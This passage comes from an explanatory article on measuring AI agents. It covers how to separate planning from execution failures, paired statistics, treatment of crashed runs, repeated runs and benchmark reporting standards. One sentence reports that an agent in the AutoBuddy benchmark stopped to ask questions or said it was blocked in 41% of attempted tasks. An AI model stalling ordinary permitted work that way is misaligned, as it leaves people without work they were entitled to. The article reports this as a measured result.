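The importance of planning therefore depends on what the tester fixes first. Correcting the plans adds 8 points while execution is still poor, but 20 points once execution is perfect. Perfecting execution adds 38 points before the plans are corrected and 50 afterwards. Averaging over the two orders gives 14 points for planning and 44 for execution, which add up to 58. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, splits the 12 shared tasks equally by convention.

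If an agent with correct plans and perfect execution completed only 94 of 100 tasks, the other 6 failures would probably come from the environment or the test. Without testing both repairs together, a tester can't separate tasks that need both from tasks that nobody could complete.

### A robot that two different changes could fix

Real repairs can also overlap. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, studied simulated robots directed by Claude Opus 5.5. The agent decides what to do, then hands over to a separately trained controller for physical work such as grasping a cup. The researchers started from an existing system and replaced its controller, its rules for handing over, or both. These are the success rates on 50 tasks in randomised scenes:

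| | Old handover rules | New handover rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old controller | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| New controller | 93.0% | 98.4% |

The new controller alone adds 21 points and the new rules alone add 14, but together they add only 26.4. If neither change made a successful run fail, at least 8.6% of runs failed originally but would have succeeded with either change alone.

A controller works reliably only from positions similar to those it was trained on. If the agent hands over control from somewhere else, the grasp may fail. Training the controller on a wider range of positions can prevent this, and so can telling the agent to move closer first. Since either change can prevent the failure, there is no single answer to whether the agent or the controller caused it.

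The traces alone could have misled a labeller here into thinking that the agent's corrections did harm. In the old system, runs in which the agent moved the arm and called the controller again succeeded only 36.8% of the time, against 90.6% for other runs. But the agent made these corrections only after an earlier attempt had fallen short, and Fang and colleagues point out that those runs may have been harder to begin with. The replacement experiment avoids this bias because all four systems faced the same tasks.

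The result still applies to only one combination of model, controller and rules. Fang and colleagues kept the new controller and rules and tried other language models on 30 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 98.7% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 67.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed in nearly a third of runs with the same controller and rules, but someone who tested only Opus 5.5 might conclude that the agent is hardly ever the problem.

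Agent S2 shows that a component's measured contribution can differ from its share of the labelled failures. On 65 tasks with up to 50 steps each, adding grounding specialists raised the score by 4.6 percentage points (3 tasks). Revising the plan after every subgoal, instead of only after a failure, raised it by 6.2 points (4 tasks). These gains are almost equal, though imprecise with so few tasks, yet planning errors were the most frequent remaining failures. The two measures can differ because labels count only the failures that remain, while removing a component shows how much it was already helping.

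### What a supplied part brings with it

A correct plan usually contains facts as well as steps. If a tester gives the agent a plan that begins "cancel the check-in", the agent learns that the customer has checked in, which it could have found by reading the booking. Some of the resulting gain in score then comes from that fact. Testing the agent with the fact but no plan would separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the steps.

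Perfect execution has a similar problem. If the agent's plan says "hold a seat on the best flight", the person carrying it out has to decide what "best" means and may repair the plan without saying so. A program that follows only exact instructions avoids this, but it may reject a plan that a sensible person would understand. The tester has to choose a rule for handling vague steps in advance and apply it to every plan.

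If giving an agent a correct plan raises its score only slightly, the agent's own planning may still have been at fault, because it may have ignored the supplied plan or kept following it after it went out of date.

Replacing a part also doesn't show why the original failed. A correct plan may help because the agent lacked knowledge, misread the request or forgot a rule, and each problem needs a different fix. Testers can look for the cause in the traces, and a replacement experiment can narrow down which ones to read. In the invented example, the 38 tasks fixed by perfect execution alone are a good place to start, because the tester already knows that the agent's plans for them were sound.

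## How to report the difference in benchmark results

A plan-only score and a live score are easy to misread when they appear side by side. The reader needs to know whether both come from the same tasks, how the tester graded each version, what tools and information the agent had, and how the tester handled broken runs. If a benchmark averages both kinds of task into one score, the reader can't even tell how large the difference is.

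### How an average can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, some plan-only and some live. Agent A succeeds on 90% of the plan-only tasks and 40% of the live ones. Agent B succeeds on 70% and 55%.

| Mix of tasks | Agent A's average | Agent B's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 plan-only, 20 live | 80% | 67% |
| 20 plan-only, 80 live | 50% | 58% |

Agent A has the higher average score whenever more than about 43% of the tasks are plan-only, so the designers' choice of task mix determines which agent ranks first. An airline should prefer A if it wants draft plans for its clerks to check and B if it wants an agent to exchange tickets on its own, but the average doesn't show this.

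A rising average of planning and execution scores is hard to interpret, because better plans alone could raise it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that success on parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole.

### 200 tasks, counted in pairs

In a hypothetical comparison, a tester gives an agent 200 booking tasks, each with matched planning and live versions, and runs each version once. The agent writes 150 valid plans and passes 96 live runs.

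| | Live run passes | Live run fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid plan | 88 | 62 | 150 |
| Invalid plan | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The totals show that 75% of plans were valid and 48% of live runs succeeded, a gap of 27 points. The individual cells are more useful for closing that gap. The 62 tasks with a valid plan but a failed live run are the place to look for execution and environment failures. On 8 tasks the agent succeeded only live, perhaps because it saw something during the run that it had not accounted for in its plan.

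Some of the 42 tasks that the agent failed in both versions may be faulty. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. One failure in each version is much weaker evidence, but it is a good reason to check the task by replaying a known correct solution.

Because both scores come from the same tasks, the uncertainty in the gap depends on the tasks where the two results differ:

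- Gap: (62 − 8) / 200 = 27 points
- Standard error: √(62 + 8 − (62 − 8)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 3.7 points
- 95% interval: 27 ± 1.96 × 3.7, or about 20 to 34 points

Readers with only the two percentages can't do this calculation, because totals of 150 and 96 are compatible with the agent succeeding only in the live environment on anywhere from 0 to 50 tasks. The interval would be 21 to 33 points with 0 such tasks and 15 to 39 points with 50.

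The same problem affects the October 2026 study of planning problems. With the simplest method in each version, GPT-4o solved 23 of 40 problems by planning and 16 by acting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did not test this gap for significance. McNemar's test, which they used for other comparisons, is based only on tasks where two results differ. By that test, the gap of seven problems would be significant only if GPT-4o solved at most one problem by acting that it failed by planning. The two scores don't show whether it did, so a tester should publish the result for every task.

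### Twelve runs that broke

Suppose that 12 of the 104 failed live runs ended because the test server crashed, and that the agent had written valid plans for nine of those tasks. The tester can treat the crashes in three ways:

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Live success | Plan-only success | Gap | Paired 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 96 of 200 (48.0%) | 150 of 200 (75.0%) | 27.0 points | 20 to 34 |
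| Exclude those tasks | 96 of 188 (51.1%) | 141 of 188 (75.0%) | 23.9 points | 17 to 31 |
| Assume they all passed | 108 of 200 (54.0%) | 150 of 200 (75.0%) | 21.0 points | 14 to 28 |

Counting crashes as failures shows what customers would experience if the airline's own servers crashed as often. It also stops a tester from excluding awkward failures by labelling them as crashes. But a server that crashed less often would raise the score even if the agent didn't change.

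Excluding crashed runs is better for comparing agents, provided that those runs would have passed about as often as the rest. This assumption may well be false, because long tasks give a server more time to crash and are often harder. In Anthropic's memory experiment, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

Assuming that all 12 crashed runs would have passed is too generous for an estimate, but it gives an upper limit on the effect of the crashes. Here they could account for at most 6 points of the 27-point difference.

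Publishing all three figures lets readers compare the result with others. Suppose a second agent scores 50% live on the same tasks with no crashes. The first agent, with its twelve crashes, ranks below the second if crashes count as failures and above it if they don't.

A tester who excludes a task should remove it from both the plan-only and the execution scores. In this example, the plan-only score stays at 75% only because nine of the twelve excluded tasks (75%) had valid plans. If all twelve had valid plans, the plan-only score on the remaining tasks would be 73.4%, and comparing the 51.1% execution score with the original 75% would overstate the gap by 1.6 points.

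A tester who reruns crashed tasks should identify them from the server's logs, using a rule chosen in advance, and publish the number of reruns. Otherwise the agent may get a second attempt at tasks it failed without a crash. The same rule should apply to plan-only runs, which can also break, for example when the model's provider has an outage.

### Why one run per task is not enough

A 48% live score can come from two very different agents. One passes the same 96 tasks every time, and the other has a 48% chance on every task. Three runs per task would separate them:

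| | Passes at least one run in three | Passes all three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same 96 tasks every time | 48% of tasks | 48% of tasks |
| 48% chance on every task | 86% of tasks | 11% of tasks |

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, while pass^3 requires all three to succeed. Anthropic recommends pass@3 for tools where one success is enough and pass^3 for agents that customers rely on. A clerk can ask for three draft plans and use the best, but an agent that has charged a customer's card twice can't undo the second charge by trying again. Comparing the best of three plans with a single live run exaggerates the gap between planning and execution, because only the plans get extra attempts.

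Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that developers can fix the tasks an agent always fails or route them to a person, but can't do this if the failures change from run to run. The comment draws on a study that ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The measure of reliability combined consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well agents predicted their own failures. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are older than today's frontier models.

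The same researchers found that wrong answer keys badly distort reliability measures. If the key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and is confident in its answer looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

The simple paired formula no longer applies when each task is run several times, because repeated runs of one task don't count as separate tasks. A tester can instead average the runs within each task and then compute the interval across tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a more complex statistical model in its publication AI 800-3, which in many cases measures uncertainty more precisely. NIST demonstrated the method with 22 AI models on three question-answering benchmarks, so it's less clear how much it would help with live agents.

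### Separate scores for finding work and doing it

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how separate columns for planning and execution can be informative. The benchmark simulates an organisation in which nobody tells the agent what to do. The agent first reads an employee's email, chats and files, then lists the employee's unfinished tasks. It can't change anything at this stage, so the stage resembles a plan-only test. The agent then carries out each correctly identified task in a new session, and a program checks what it changed.

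Each of the 17 models ran three times on the same 120 tasks. The first column below is the share of tasks found, the second is the average score on the tasks found, and the third is the average score over all tasks, counting a task never found as zero.

| Model | Tasks found | Execution score | End-to-end score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.3% | 0.697 | 0.592 |
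| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.7% | 0.430 | 0.297 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 0.471 | 0.234 |

GPT-6.1 Sol found more tasks than any other model but ranked seventh overall, because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41.0% of the tasks it attempted. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost most of its credit by failing to find tasks. A developer would need to fix different things in these two agents, but the end-to-end score alone does not show this.

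The scores in the execution column are hard to compare because each model attempted only the tasks it had found. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted about 60 and GPT-5.4 mini about 84, so Haiku's higher execution score may only mean that it found easier tasks. The end-to-end column doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't count unnecessary work. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it treated about 68 finished requests in each run as still open, which would probably matter a great deal to an employer.

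If the harness fails before the program has scored any of an employee's tasks for that day, Chen and colleagues drop those tasks from the run. If it fails while the agent is carrying out a task, they give the agent zero. The same kind of fault can therefore lower the score or be left out of it, depending on when it happens.

Another of their rules can only raise an agent's score. When one task changes records that a second task depends on, the researchers exclude the second task if the agent fails it but count it if the agent passes. This affected zero to seven tasks per run. For an agent with 60 points on 120 tasks, excluding seven failures would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.53. That increase is small compared with most of the differences in the table, but larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 (0.680). The three treatments of broken runs would also work here.

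### Valid plans that achieve almost nothing

A plan can satisfy every rule and still be bad. If a customer asks only for "a flight to Frankfurt after noon", a valid plan could send her through two other airports overnight. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores validity and quality separately. Its agents plan satellite missions, for example by deciding which satellite photographs which place and when. The agents can write code and check drafts, but no satellite carries out the plans, so for the mission itself this is a plan-only test.

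A program first checks whether the plan is physically possible. An invalid plan gets zero, and a valid one gets a score for how much it achieves. These are some of the results on 35 test cases, five of which involve stereo imaging, or photographing a place from two angles:

| Agent | Valid plans | Stereo imaging, mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 35 of 35 | 68.91 |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 35 of 35 | 0.25 |
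| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 35 | 13.00 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 of 35 | 19.16 |

Kimi K2.6 tied for the best validity score but scored almost zero on stereo imaging. The photographs it planned could be taken, but they often didn't overlap the way a stereo pair must. The best conventional solvers averaged 96.05 on the same five cases.

Scoring invalid plans as zero makes the quality column harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro had only one invalid plan overall, so its score of 13.00 must mostly reflect poor plans. Claude Opus 4.6 had nine, and its score of 19.16 could come from one very good plan and four invalid ones, or from five weak plans. Showing the number of valid plans beside each quality score would prevent this confusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions for stereo imaging were ambiguous about the sign of one angle, which may have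 caused some of these failures.

### Runs that succeed after an invalid action

Validity also needs its own column in live tests. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, had a program replay each run and find the first tool call that was impossible when the agent made it. From this they compute several measures:

- the share of runs with no invalid call at all
- the recovery rate, meaning the share of runs with an invalid call that still succeed
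- the average share of a run that comes before the first invalid call, so a ten-call run whose fourth call is invalid scores 0.3

One study used 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard to compare agents that followed an unchecked plan with agents whose plan had first been checked by a language model.

| Model and plan | No invalid call | Final success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
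| GPT-5.4, checked plan | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, unchecked plan | 5% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, checked plan | 88% | 79% |

The two GPT-5.4 agents look identical by final success, but the unchecked one made an invalid call in more than half of its runs. With Llama 4 Maverick and an unchecked plan, only 10 of the 200 runs had no invalid call. All 10 succeeded, and so did 138 of the other 190. If the first invalid call had ended the run, success would have been 5% instead of 74%.

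A validator rejects a written plan for one impossible step, while most live tests let the agent recover from one. A plan-only score of 60% would therefore make acting look helpful next to Llama's live score of 74%, but very harmful next to the 5%. A tester should publish both live figures and state what happens after an invalid action. The rule behind the 5% is even stricter than the one Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used, because malformed calls count too.

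The recovery rate is misleading without the number of runs that needed recovery. With GPT-5.4, the agent with the checked plan recovered from none of its invalid calls, while the agent with the unchecked plan recovered from 88%. But the first agent made invalid calls in only 12 runs, compared with 106 for the second.

Checking the plan helped on other tasks but brought no consistent benefit on airline and shop tasks from τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. GPT-5.4 made its fewest invalid calls with no separate plan, but its final success was highest with an unchecked plan. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans go out of date as the simulated customer responds, though they didn't test this.

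### What to say about the setup

For the invented comparison of 200 tasks, the tester could publish a description like this beside the scores:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | The same 200 booking tasks in both versions, all solvable |
| Grading | Plans: validator. Live: final booking, plus a check that the customer agreed to the fee |
| Model and harness | Exact model version, provider and reasoning setting, and whether the harness keeps reasoning between actions |
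| Budget | Plans: one response of up to 30,000 tokens. Live: 60 calls and 30 minutes |
| Memory, live | 2 GB guaranteed, 6 GB limit |
| After an invalid action | The system returns an error and the run continues |
| Runs | One per task in each version |
| Broken runs | 12 live, none plan-only, none rerun |
| Average cost | Plans: $0.02. Live: $0.11 |

Anthropic recommends publishing both memory figures, the guaranteed amount and the limit. A tester should set them far enough apart that brief peaks in memory use don't stop a run, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. Anthropic also suggests running public coding tests at several times and on several days. Its engineers have noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, although they haven't measured this formally.

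Anthropic also advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. That is a sensible minimum, but on a small benchmark a 3-point lead is unconvincing even when the setups match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the 3.1-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra is about two tasks. In the invented comparison, the live score has a margin of about 7 points either way just from chance in which tasks were chosen.

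The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators always grade outputs by the same criteria. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do. The same reasoning applies to comparing plans with live runs. A tester can adapt the instructions to each version of the test, but should put similar effort into both and grade them by the same rules.

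The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns against adjusting prompts on the tasks used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the result. With 200 tasks, that would leave only 40 to 60 for the result. At 50 tasks, the margin on the 27-point gap would double to about 15 points either way. A tester measuring a gap would therefore do better to write some extra tasks for adjusting the prompts.

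### Version numbers that say what to rerun

A benchmark changes as its maintainers repair it, so a score needs a version number. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used three-part numbers that tell testers what to do with old results:

| Number that changes | Example of a change | What to do with old runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New tasks, changed instructions, more memory | Run the agents again |
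| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | A checker that no longer rejects correct solutions | Grade the old runs again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Corrected documentation | Keep the old scores |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers that look like Terminal-Bench's but have different meanings. The first number marks a significant change of design, the second marks additions or adjustments, and the third marks bug fixes. Adding a few tasks would therefore probably change the second number, though adding tasks to Terminal-Bench means running every agent again. Repairing a faulty checker could count as a bug fix and change only the third number, so a reader used to Terminal-Bench would wrongly keep the old scores.

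Terminal-Bench's system is more useful for comparing results because it describes the effect on scores instead of the size of the change. It also requires testers to save each run's final state, since they can't regrade a run from its pass or fail result alone.

When a benchmark has a plan-only test and a live test, a change may affect the results of only one. If the server is given more memory, the live test must be rerun, but the plan-only results remain valid. If a sentence about a €60 fee is added to the information the agent receives in both tests, both must be rerun. After any change, the tester should recompute the table of paired results using plan-only and live results that apply to the same version of the benchmark.

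### Existing standards, and who meets them

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end their study with four recommendations for anyone who claims that an agent can plan:

- report executability, kinds of failure and recognition of impossible tasks, as well as success
- state whether the system only wrote plans or also acted
- include tasks that have no solution
- report cost

Impossible tasks should have their own column, because an agent that calls every task impossible would get full marks on them. The study follows all four recommendations. It found that a live run cost $0.031 on average and a plan-only run $0.007. Each model ran only once per method and problem, so the study doesn't meet Princeton's standard of repeated runs.

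Other researchers meet different parts of these standards. Chen and colleagues ran every model three times and published the spread. Wang and colleagues state the two-hour time limit, processors and memory, and give 95% intervals for their scores. Rezaeian and colleagues recommend reporting invalid calls, recovery, final success and cost together, but they give the cost of each method for only one of their three benchmarks and ran each task only once per model and method. Published results on live websites have been less complete, and most of those compared in *Emergence WebVoyager* included no explanation of how blocked runs were counted.

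Official guidance is voluntary and still incomplete on agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers language models and agents. According to Princeton University, it recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each task alongside the totals, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It presents the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and certainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and oppose presenting a single run as proof that an agent is reliable.

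That requirement would be expensive for live tests. At the hypothetical prices above, five runs of all 200 tasks would cost $110 live and $20 plan-only, but a long task on a frontier model can cost far more. A tester who can't afford five runs of everything could repeat a random sample of tasks in both versions, which would at least show how much the results vary between runs.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guidance in July 2026. The Network left agent evaluations out of scope but noted that many of the practices apply to them. It asks evaluators to report uncertainty, keep full logs, sort failures into categories, and check automatic graders against human judgements on a sample. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft, the Princeton work and a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.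 A tester comparing plans with live runs therefore has official international guidance for the plans, but is referred to other work for the live runs.
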